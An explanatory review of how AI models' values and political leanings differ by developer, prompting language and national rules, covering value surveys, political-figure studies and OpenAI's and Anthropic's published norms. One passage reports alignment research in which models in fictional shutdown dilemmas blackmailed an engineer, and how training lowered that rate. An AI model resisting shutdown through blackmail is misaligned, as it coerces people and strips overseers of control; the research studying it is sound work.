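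Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets political norms for Claude that resemble those of a civil servant. Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum, give balanced information on contested questions and generally keep its own opinions on them to itself. On culture, Anthropic wants Claude to act in ways that people from very different traditions could accept, and to be wary of making the world more uniform. Claude is meant to weigh these principles, and the document sets only a few absolute prohibitions.

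OpenAI's rules look more like a legal code. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority:

- Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
- System rules, which only OpenAI can change.
- Instructions from companies that build products on the model.
- Instructions from users.
- Guidelines, which the context alone can override. A request to talk like a pirate, for example, lifts the guideline against swearing.

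This ranking limits how far OpenAI can adapt its own products, such as ChatGPT, to a country. Localisation, which means fitting a product to a local language or market, may change the guidelines but nothing ranked above them, except to comply with local law. OpenAI could therefore choose a different tone for a Saudi or German version of ChatGPT, but could change its principles only if a government required it. OpenAI commits to being open about significant legally required changes, especially where they could affect fundamental human rights. These passages date from October 2025. The summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not mention any change to them.

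OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes objectivity as the default for users of different cultures and political views. The company's Model Spec also has the model write from almost any viewpoint when a user asks.

Both companies leave a difficult judgement to whoever applies the rules, which is increasingly a model. Before it can balance the sides of a contested question, the model has to determine whether the question is contested, and that differs by country. The death penalty is a live political issue in the United States but settled in Norway, so an answer that sounds neutral to Americans because it carefully weighs both sides sounds rather odd to Norwegians.

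### Asking the public about the rules

OpenAI has tried to check its rules against public opinion. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. A third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI's staff wrote three of the four answers with a model's help to cover different opinions, which avoids some of the narrowness that Zhang and colleagues found.

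OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, then compared its rankings with those of the participants, who were not asked to read the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, with most of the disagreement over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret, partly because chance agreement would be 50% if it counts pairs of answers. The model had also been trained on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people whatever the Spec contained. OpenAI acknowledges this influence.

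OpenAI's staff and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives three of the outcomes:

| Public suggestion | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted |
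| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected, because of the risk of mass individual targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, pending more research and safeguards |

OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec included several clarifications from the exercise. A month later, the company said it would allow erotica for adults after all. When people objected, chief executive Sam Altman replied that OpenAI was not "the moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

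The adopted change is a clarification that few people in any country would notice. This is partly because OpenAI looked for preferences shared across the whole group of participants. A view held by most of the Kenyan participants but few others would not have qualified. OpenAI recognises that no single default will satisfy everyone on some questions, and suggests it could one day offer several sets of defaults.

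### Legal duties in China and the United States

Governments also write rules for models. The broadest are China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. Although called interim, the measures have no expiry date. Their stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations.

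Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. The article forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics when they choose training data and design their models.

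Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing process.

Other articles regulate post-training directly. Developers who use human labelling must write clear labelling rules that conform to the Measures, train the labellers and check samples of their work. When a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Instructions for Chinese raters therefore have to reflect the law, and this is probably one reason Chinese chatbots refuse questions on political subjects. The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A Brazilian firm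 that downloads an open-weight Chinese model has no duties under them, but the model may still have been trained to comply with them.

The American rules cover only what the federal government buys. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means prioritising "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025) and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas, for which the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's stated aim is reliable output, not regulation of the private market.

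The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate them. Agencies must also write the principles into new contracts. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passed these instructions to the department's contracting staff in May, describing the aim as public trust and institutional credibility. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, the OMB memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

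The order requires less of vendors than its title suggests. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists exemptions for national security systems, models under free open-source licences and contractors' incidental administrative use. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle largely by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, specifications and test results. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

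A Chinese company needs government approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public, while an American company risks losing federal customers if it doesn't follow federal rules. The American rules could still affect other users, because a developer may find it easier to sell the same model to agencies and the public than to train two.

### How far written rules reach into behaviour

A model may not follow the rules its developer publishes. OpenAI states in the Model Spec that its released models do not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic has published the most detailed experiments on whether training can close this gap, but the behaviour it studied has little to do with culture.

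In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an AI system could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

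They then tried a different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This worked as well as a set of dilemma examples 28 times larger, and the model also did better on a broader safety audit. The text of the constitution mattered. In the last step of preparing the conversations, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 19% to about 1%.

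Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AI systems behaving well, also cut the rate of blackmail in another test from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall more of the constitution tended to behave better. But a model could recall the rules without fully adopting them. Its answers differed depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. In related work listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers found that teaching models the content of their written rules beforehand improves what they learn from later training.

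The most obvious method, training on situations like those in the test, worked poorly in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model that Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others.

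The researchers did not test political or cultural viewpoints, such as whether Claude is equally even-handed about Kashmir in Hindi, Urdu and English. Such a test would be harder to score, because people from India and Pakistan can agree more easily on whether a model has committed blackmail than on whether it has been fair.

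## What models answer on surveys of human values

To find out whose values a model expresses, researchers usually give it a questionnaire that thousands of people have already answered, then calculate which population its answers resemble most.

### The questionnaires

The World Values Survey has questioned people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. For its seventh wave, from 2017 to early 2022, interviewers mostly visited people at home, and the samples represent each country's adults. In one block of questions, respondents rate how justifiable they find divorce, abortion, euthanasia and other actions, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Rystrøm and colleagues point out that some scholars doubt that answers from different countries are fully comparable.

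The Inglehart–Welzel map uses the survey answers to place each country on the two scales that Zhang and colleagues used, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. A country's position depends on ten measures, including trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God, and views on abortion and homosexuality. Principal component analysis finds the two weighted combinations of these measures that capture most of the variation between countries. Researchers then apply the same weights to a model's answers to place the model on the map with the countries.

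The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures what people base their moral judgements on. Its second version has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. One loyalty statement is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country".

A third questionnaire, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, has 24 questions, many of them about work. It produces scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (the acceptance of unequal power). Hofstede's first survey covered 116,000 people connected with IBM in 40 countries. Critics object that it treats each country as a single culture and that its results may be out of date, according to *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022).

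### Calculating the resemblance

One common measure is cosine similarity on standardised answers. Researchers standardise each respondent's answers by subtracting that respondent's average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. They then compare the model's standardised answers (a₁, a₂ and so on) with one person's (b₁, b₂ and so on):

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

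The result runs from –1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. Suppose that a model and two invented people rate how justifiable three things are:

| | Divorce | Casual sex | Death penalty | Differences from own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3, 0, –3 |
| American | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2, –1, –1 |
| Chinese person | 4 | 2 | 9 | –1, –3, 4 |

The standard deviations cancel out of the formula, so the differences in the last column are enough to calculate similarity. The model's similarity to the American is (6 + 0 + 3) ÷ (√18 × √6) = 0.87. Its similarity to the Chinese person is (–3 + 0 – 12) ÷ (√18 × √26) = –0.69.

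An American who answered 10, 7 and 7 would also score 0.87. This is useful because some people choose higher numbers whatever the question. But the measure also misses a real difference if one population finds all three things more acceptable than another does.

### Early results from American models

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) used the World Values Survey to compare one of OpenAI's GPT models with 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model answered each question 1,000 times. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across 49 countries, the greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less it tended to resemble the model (correlation of –0.70). The researchers described the model's answers as WEIRD, an acronym for Western,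 educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. On some measures, though, the model did not resemble any country.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) found a similar lean. According to the summary in Asseri and Asseri's *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), naming a country or using its language moved the answers only partway towards that country's and sometimes produced stereotypes.

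Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart–Welzel map of cultural values. The models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which they attributed to the training text. EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map* reproduces the resulting map, which covers 107 countries and territories. All three studies tested American models, so they could not separate the influence of American developers from that of the text all developers share.

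### Ten Chinese and ten American models

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models. The Chinese models included versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Ernie, and the American ones came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about what is justifiable.

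The researchers gave the questionnaires in English and Chinese. They also varied the persona that the system prompt told the model to adopt, which was Chinese, American, or of no stated nationality. Every model answered each version 20 times. The human samples were 517 Chinese people and 515 Americans for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese people and 2,357 Americans for the World Values Survey.

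All the models resembled the American participants more than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, a model's similarity to a Chinese participant was on average 0.30 lower than its similarity to an American. This gap was about 0.285 for Chinese models and about 0.315 for American ones, so the interaction between participants' nationality and the model's origin was only .03. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the researchers found no evidence in this comparison that a model's origin made any difference.

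The World Values Survey result comes from only 15 of the 20 models. The researchers excluded Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Ernie 4.5 because they refused some questions, including whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 attempts. Models answered more readily when they had a persona, so the researchers had to exclude only three from that analysis, and the lean towards Americans remained.

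A few questions accounted for much of the gap. Models and Americans both found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and found corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the gap came from the statements about care, which models and Americans rated highest and Chinese participants rated about average.

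On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Haslett and colleagues found that the average of the Chinese participants' answers was slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. This could happen if Chinese participants differed more among themselves, so that no single set of answers matched them well. The models might then resemble Americans partly because Americans' answers are easier to match. This can't be the whole explanation, since each of the 20 models leaned toward Americans much more than the Chinese average did. On the World Values Survey, the Chinese average matched Chinese individuals better, as one would expect, so the models' results on that survey are easier to interpret.

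Haslett and colleagues suggest several causes, including the amount of English on the web, training on the output of American models, and a standard of harmlessness that puts care first. They could not test these causes because they compared only finished chat models.

The models in their study are now at least a year old. In a July 2026 article quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models. Most fell in the self-expression half of the map, but they were far apart. On the scale from traditional to secular, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the models' range, while GPT-4o was almost level with R1. Two models from the same developer can therefore differ more than models from different countries.

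### A different result from debate statements

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website. Each model set out the arguments on both sides before answering. The researchers then scored the answers on Hofstede's dimensions. Agreeing that "Unpaid internships should be banned", for example, counted as low acceptance of unequal power. The American models generally agreed with that statement, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

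On all six dimensions, the two American models differed from the two Chinese ones in the same direction as Americans differ from Chinese people in Hofstede's scores. Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed. But this comparison used only statements on which the two pairs disagreed, which exaggerates the difference.

When the researchers gave each model all the relevant statements in its developer's main language, only Qwen came close to the Chinese pattern on every dimension. DeepSeek scored about as low as the American models on acceptance of unequal power, and highest of the four models on indulgence, which means favouring the free enjoyment of life. In English, some scores didn't divide by the developer's country. On long-term orientation, the willingness to give up immediate rewards for later ones, GPT-4.1 and Qwen both scored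 0.18 and Llama and DeepSeek both scored 1.09, on a scale from –2 to 2.

The scoring also has a weakness, because the same four models decided which dimensions each statement measured and in which direction. Four people from the United States and Europe checked a sample of 56 statements and confirmed about 95% of the models' judgements of relevance. But the researchers had no human answers to the statements, so they compared the models with Hofstede's published country scores.

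Haslett and colleagues had tested the same model, Qwen 2.5 72B, and found it closer to Americans. The disagreement must therefore come from the questions and the scoring. The debate statements are mostly about public policy, while the 19 survey questions are largely about personal conduct and punishment. A model could resemble Chinese people on hierarchy at work and Americans on divorce.

### DeepSeek on Hofstede's own questions

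Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave Hofstede's 24 questions to two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models. For each of the six dimensions, they took the difference between a model's score and a country's published score, then added the six differences. Some of the totals appear below. A smaller total means a closer match.

| Model | Prompting language | Persona | Distance from US | Distance from China |
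|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | None | 68.5 | 298.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese | Chinese | 63.25 | 243.25 |
| GPT-5 | English | None | 76.75 | 222.75 |
| GPT-4 | English | None | 191.75 | 127.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | English | None | 155 | 240 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chinese | None | 182.75 | 89.25 |

Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under every combination of language and persona. With Chinese prompts and a Chinese persona, DeepSeek-V3 was slightly closer to the United States than by default. The best match with China came from an American model, GPT-4.1, when the researchers prompted it in Chinese.

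These distances are uncertain because Hofstede's formula for each dimension includes a constant that researchers choose themselves, and Asseri and Asseri point out that nobody has published the constants behind the country scores. If Luther and Brown had chosen a constant 20 points higher for one dimension, every model's score on it would have risen by 20 points, moving some models closer to China and others farther away. Luther and Brown also changed the questions to ask about "the average person" so that the models would answer, which means the answers may show what a model assumes about people in general rather than its default viewpoint.

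### Changing the language or the persona

In Haslett and colleagues' study, a model's similarity to participants on the World Values Survey questions was 0.042 higher when the prompt was in their language, 0.038 higher when the persona had their nationality, and 0.008 higher when the model came from their country. Switching from English to Chinese therefore raises similarity to Chinese people by about 0.04 and lowers similarity to Americans by the same amount, which closes about 0.08 of the average gap of 0.30 between the two. The prompting language had about five times the effect of the developer's country, but neither effect was nearly large enough to remove the models' greater similarity to Americans.

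Language can also change how models compare with each other. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave three OpenAI models and recent Qwen and Mistral models the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass, a set of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. All the models came out economically left-wing and socially libertarian in both languages.

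Within that region, some models' positions shifted noticeably between English and Spanish. GPT-3.5 was 1.05 points further right on economics in Spanish than in English. That shift equals 88% of the average gap between the three OpenAI models, but only 5.7% of the full range of economic scores in the study. GPT-4o was the most right-wing of the three in English, while GPT-3.5 was the most right-wing in Spanish. Qwen became more right-wing and less libertarian in Spanish, while GPT-5.2 became more libertarian. The study had no human sample, and the researchers acknowledge that the English and Spanish questionnaires may not be equivalent.

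When a model's answers change with the language, they do not necessarily move closer to the views of that language's speakers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with survey results from different countries. The judgements varied by language, but the variation did not reproduce the differences between countries. The judgements still matched the survey results from WEIRD countries best.

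Personas also have mixed effects. Luther and Brown's *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a companion study of eight models and six countries, found that naming the country reduced the total distance from the six countries for seven models but increased it for Llama 3.1. When told they were French, all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France.

Asseri and Asseri avoided the problem of the unknown constants by comparing a model's personas with each other. They gave 12 Saudi and 12 matching American personas to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each possible answer and never writes text. Without a persona, its answers were closer to those of its American personas than to those of its Saudi personas. Switching from an American to a Saudi persona moved the answers in the direction of the difference between the two countries' published scores, by 87% of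 that difference in English and 62% in Arabic.

The resulting Saudi profile was still inaccurate. In English, the personas exaggerated the difference between Saudis and Americans on indulgence almost threefold and reversed the difference on long-term orientation. Asking a chatbot to answer as a Saudi may therefore give a distorted picture of Saudi values.

### How much of the result comes from the questionnaire

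In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) make the fullest case that the Western result partly reflects how researchers survey models. They repeated Tao and colleagues' method with 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. Three features of the method could affect the answers.

The most basic limitation of these surveys is forced choice. Haslett and colleagues, for example, told each model to respond only with a number. People rarely use chatbots this way, and a model may give a different view when it can explain itself. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared bare scores with answers that followed written reasoning, and a model's most probable output with many outputs drawn at random.

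These choices greatly changed the results. With reasoning and randomly sampled outputs, a Mistral model's distance from the American averages was 0.022, similar to the distance between two Western countries. When Libovický kept the reasoning but took the most probable output, the distance was 0.188. The largest distance between any two countries in his comparison, Germany and Iran, was 0.069.

A close match on average can also be misleading, because a model may not reproduce the links between people's answers. People who want a larger role for religion, for instance, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický checked whether the links found in human surveys appeared across repeated runs of a model. The Mistral setup with the closest averages matched the average American, but the links between its answers differed more from those of Americans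 than any two of the countries differed from each other. All four of his models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

Wording is another source of error. Nguyen and Ahmad gave every question with 30 different system prompts, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the Inglehart–Welzel map, comparable to the distance between actual countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. To judge whether such variation matters, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a ratio for each model and question:

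noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio adds the standard deviation of a model's answers between runs to the standard deviation between wordings, then divides the sum by the standard deviation of the models' averages. For example, if these are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.6 points, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 1.6 = 1.25. A ratio above 1 means the model's own inconsistency is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable pairs of model and question, or 42%. For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions.

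Refusals cause a different problem, because models tend to refuse the questions on which countries differ most. Llama 3.1 8B never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, which its developers adapted for Arabic, never answered the one on national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. Dropping such models limits the sample to those that give opinions on sensitive subjects, and rewording a question to get an answer may change what it measures.

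Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio gives more reason to doubt rankings of models than to doubt that models lean Western. Its "signal" is the variation between models, which shrinks when models agree. If all 12 models rated abortion at about 9 and Chinese people rated it at about 3, the ratio could be well above 1 even though every model's rating was far from the Chinese public's. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were in its self-expression half. On average, friendly and combative prompts pushed models further toward self-expression.

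They asked every question in English, so the lean might depend on the language. Haslett and colleagues' results suggest that it mostly doesn't, at least for Chinese. Forced choice doesn't fully explain the lean either, because Zhang and colleagues found secular and self-expressive values in answers that models wrote freely. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the general lean, but it does undermine claims about a model's exact position on the map or about small differences between developers measured with a single set of prompts.

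The surveys also provide little evidence about politics, where a developer's country might matter most. Haslett and colleagues chose questions about personal conduct partly because the Chinese data lack answers on subjects such as security and political regimes. China's rules for chatbots concentrate on state power and national unity, so a Chinese model could follow them closely and still answer questions about divorce as an American would. Buyl and colleagues instead looked for national differences in politics by comparing what models write about political figures.

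## What models write about political figures and issues

People usually ask a chatbot to say who somebody was or to write a short article on immigration, rather than to rate divorce from 1 to 10. The model then chooses what to mention and in what tone. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) criticizes political-orientation tests for not reflecting this use and for having calibration biases. Test designers also have to decide in advance which disagreements matter, and a left–right scale may miss how a Chinese model differs from a Russian one. Some researchers therefore let models write freely and then measure the text.

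### Nineteen models on 3,991 people

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared six American models, four Chinese, three Russian, three from France and Germany, two from the Gulf and one from Israel. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2024, and the published version uses answers from November and December of that year. Its 3,991 political figures came from a database of notable people built from Wikipedia. All were born after 1850 and had Wikipedia summaries in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, the six official languages of the United Nations. More than half were politicians or soldiers. People in less political occupations, such as the footballer Romelu Lukaku, had to be more famous to qualify.

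The researchers first gave a model a prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" in a language it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model chose one of five answers from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted into scores from 0 to 1. They had also tried asking for a moral evaluation, but models often refused. Presenting the text as an unnamed person's work reduced refusals.

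GPT-4o compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary to catch invented details and mistaken identities. The Chinese model Baichuan 2, for example, had described a man named Dmitry Pavlov as the physiologist known for his work with dogs. After this and two smaller checks, 257,417 of the 307,307 responses remained.

To find patterns across so many people, the researchers had GPT-4 read each English Wikipedia summary and assign tags from a list of 61. They adapted the list from the Manifesto Project, which political scientists use to classify party manifestos. The list has separate tags for support for the European Union and opposition to it. Snowden's tags reflect his emphasis on human rights and his criticism of American surveillance.

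For each combination of model and language, the researchers averaged the scores of everyone with a given tag. They then adjusted for the fact that some combinations give everyone higher scores, as answers in Arabic and Chinese tended to do. Suppose a model gives supporters of the EU 0.8 and its opponents 0.6 in English, but 0.9 and 0.7 in Chinese. Subtracting each language's average leaves +0.1 and –0.1 in both, so the model is counted as equally favorable to the EU in the two languages. Because the results are relative, they can show that one model rates China's critics lower against its own average than another does, but not which model's rating is right.

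Principal component analysis, the technique behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, reduced the 61 averages to a two-dimensional map. The horizontal axis accounts for 54.7% of the variation and runs from what the researchers call progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The vertical axis accounts for 11.3% and runs from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world. Answers in English, French and Spanish were on the progressive side, and those in the other three languages were on the conservative side. Google's Gemini was near the progressive end, as was Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values. The two Gulf models, Jais and Silma, were at the conservative end.

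### Separating the developer from the language

Answers in English, French and Spanish were very similar and favoured people associated with human rights, equality, minorities and the environment. Answers to Chinese prompts described China's supporters more favourably and its critics much less favourably. Answers to Russian prompts were more critical of the West, and answers to Arabic prompts favoured advocates of free markets.

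The differences between developers' regions were similar. Western models favoured people associated with human rights and equality, while Chinese models were particularly critical of China's opponents. The Gulf models differed most from the rest, giving lower scores to people associated with human rights, equality and minorities. Russian models gave relatively high scores to both supporters and critics of the United States, which the researchers found somewhat contradictory.

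These regional averages partly reflect differences in language, because the Gulf models answered only in Arabic and English and the Russian ones only in Russian and English, while Claude and GPT-4o answered in all six languages. In the study's most striking comparison, American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison also changes both the developer and the language, so either could explain the difference.

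Comparisons within one country and one language provide better evidence. Among American models prompted in English, Gemini was more favourable than the others to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty, centralised authority and economic self-reliance. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those associated with economic strategy and central planning. The two also took opposite sides on supporting the United States and Europe or China and Russia.

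The prompting language can't explain these differences, so they must come from the developers' choices of training text or post-training. Those choices need not be ideological. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market, while Alibaba wants to do well in international rankings. Most of the companies contributed only one model, so the study can't show whether a company's lean persists from one version to the next.

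The scoring also has a weakness, because each model rated its own text. If Gemini and Grok wrote the same paragraph about a union leader, but Gemini rated it "positive" and Grok rated it "neutral", the study would record a difference between identical texts. The researchers count a model's judgement of the text as part of its position. They rejected a single judge because its ideology would affect every score, and having every model judge every text would have cost too much. Asking people to read a small sample would have shown how much the problem matters.

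The tags are also uncertain, because nobody checked them systematically. Errors in the tags can hide or mislabel a pattern but should not favour one developer, since the same tags apply to every model. The list of people over-represents Americans and under-represents Africans.

Tijl De Bie of Ghent University, one of the study's researchers, said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could become substantial if enough people use the models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). The study doesn't measure whether the developer or the prompting language matters more.

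### Placing a model between its own arguments

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) did measure this, but defined a model's position differently. It tested 11 models from nine developers in the United States, Canada, France, China and South Korea, in 16 languages and on 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and public transport. The models wrote roughly 74,000 passages.

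For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten from neutrally worded prompts. For climate change, the position was "environmental policies". The researchers varied the wording of the prompts, the format requested and the aspect of the topic, so one prompt might be for a news article about mitigation and another for a report on the economy.

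A program called an embedder turned each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. A simple classifier then learned from the 20 argued passages to tell the two sides apart. For each neutral passage, it calculated the probability p that the passage belonged with the arguments in favour:

score = 2p – 1

A passage with p = 0.5 scores 0, and one with p = 0.7 scores 0.4. The average over the ten neutral passages is the model's *neutral point* on that topic in that language. The researchers standardised and averaged the results from three embedders. Nobody has to translate the answers or decide where the political centre lies, because each model supplies both ends of the scale.

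The researchers then divided the variation in the scores among its possible sources.

| Source of variation | Share of total | Share of systematic part |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |
| Different prompts for the same model, language and topic | 88.0% | – |

Most of the variation comes from how the request is worded. The remaining 12% is systematic, and within it language accounts for about five times as much as the model does. Random sampling doesn't explain the variation from wording, which hardly shrank when five of the models always chose the most probable next token. A single reply in any language is therefore weak evidence of a model's position.

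No language leans the same way on every topic. Language alone accounts for only 1.0% of the total variation, and its combination with topic for 6.4%. On democracy, neutral passages were closest to the case in favour when the prompt was in Arabic and farthest from it when the prompt was in Japanese. On public transport, Chinese prompts produced more favourable neutral text than Portuguese prompts did in all 11 models, but the gap narrowed or reversed on most other topics. Amayuelas and colleagues also checked whether the neutral points matched the values that speakers of each language express in the World Values Survey. They found no match, although 16 languages are too few to rule one out.

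The models shared much of this pattern. Each model's results correlated with the average of the other ten at a mean of 0.61, or about 0.9 after correction for sampling noise. Training text that all developers share could explain this, but so could the translated prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases once into each language, and every model received the same translations, so an awkward translation could shift all the models' results in the same direction.

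In one test, replacing a neutral word or phrase with a near-synonym, such as "regarding" for "about", moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. The choice of synonym therefore mattered about twice as much as the choice of model. The researchers acknowledge that they would need a second, independent set of translations to separate the effect of a language from the effect of the translations' wording. Some of the positions are also odd in any language, since few people oppose "medical services" or "urban mobility", and models may interpret a request about them differently in Thai and in German.

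Three people rated samples of the neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. Their ratings of individual passages correlated with the classifier's scores at only 0.31 to 0.37, while the ratings of the two people who read the English passages correlated with each other at 0.64. For topic averages, the correlations with the classifier were 0.51 to 0.77, so the method is more reliable for broad patterns than for individual passages.

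### Whether the two studies conflict

Buyl and colleagues conclude that models reflect the ideology of their creators, while Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that the prompting language matters far more than the model. The two conclusions are compatible because the studies measure different things. Imagine that readers could place any passage about immigration on a scale from 0 (close the borders) to 100 (open them), and that two developers' models wrote these passages:

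| | Case against | Neutral text | Case for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A's model | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Developer B's model | 30 | 60 | 90 |

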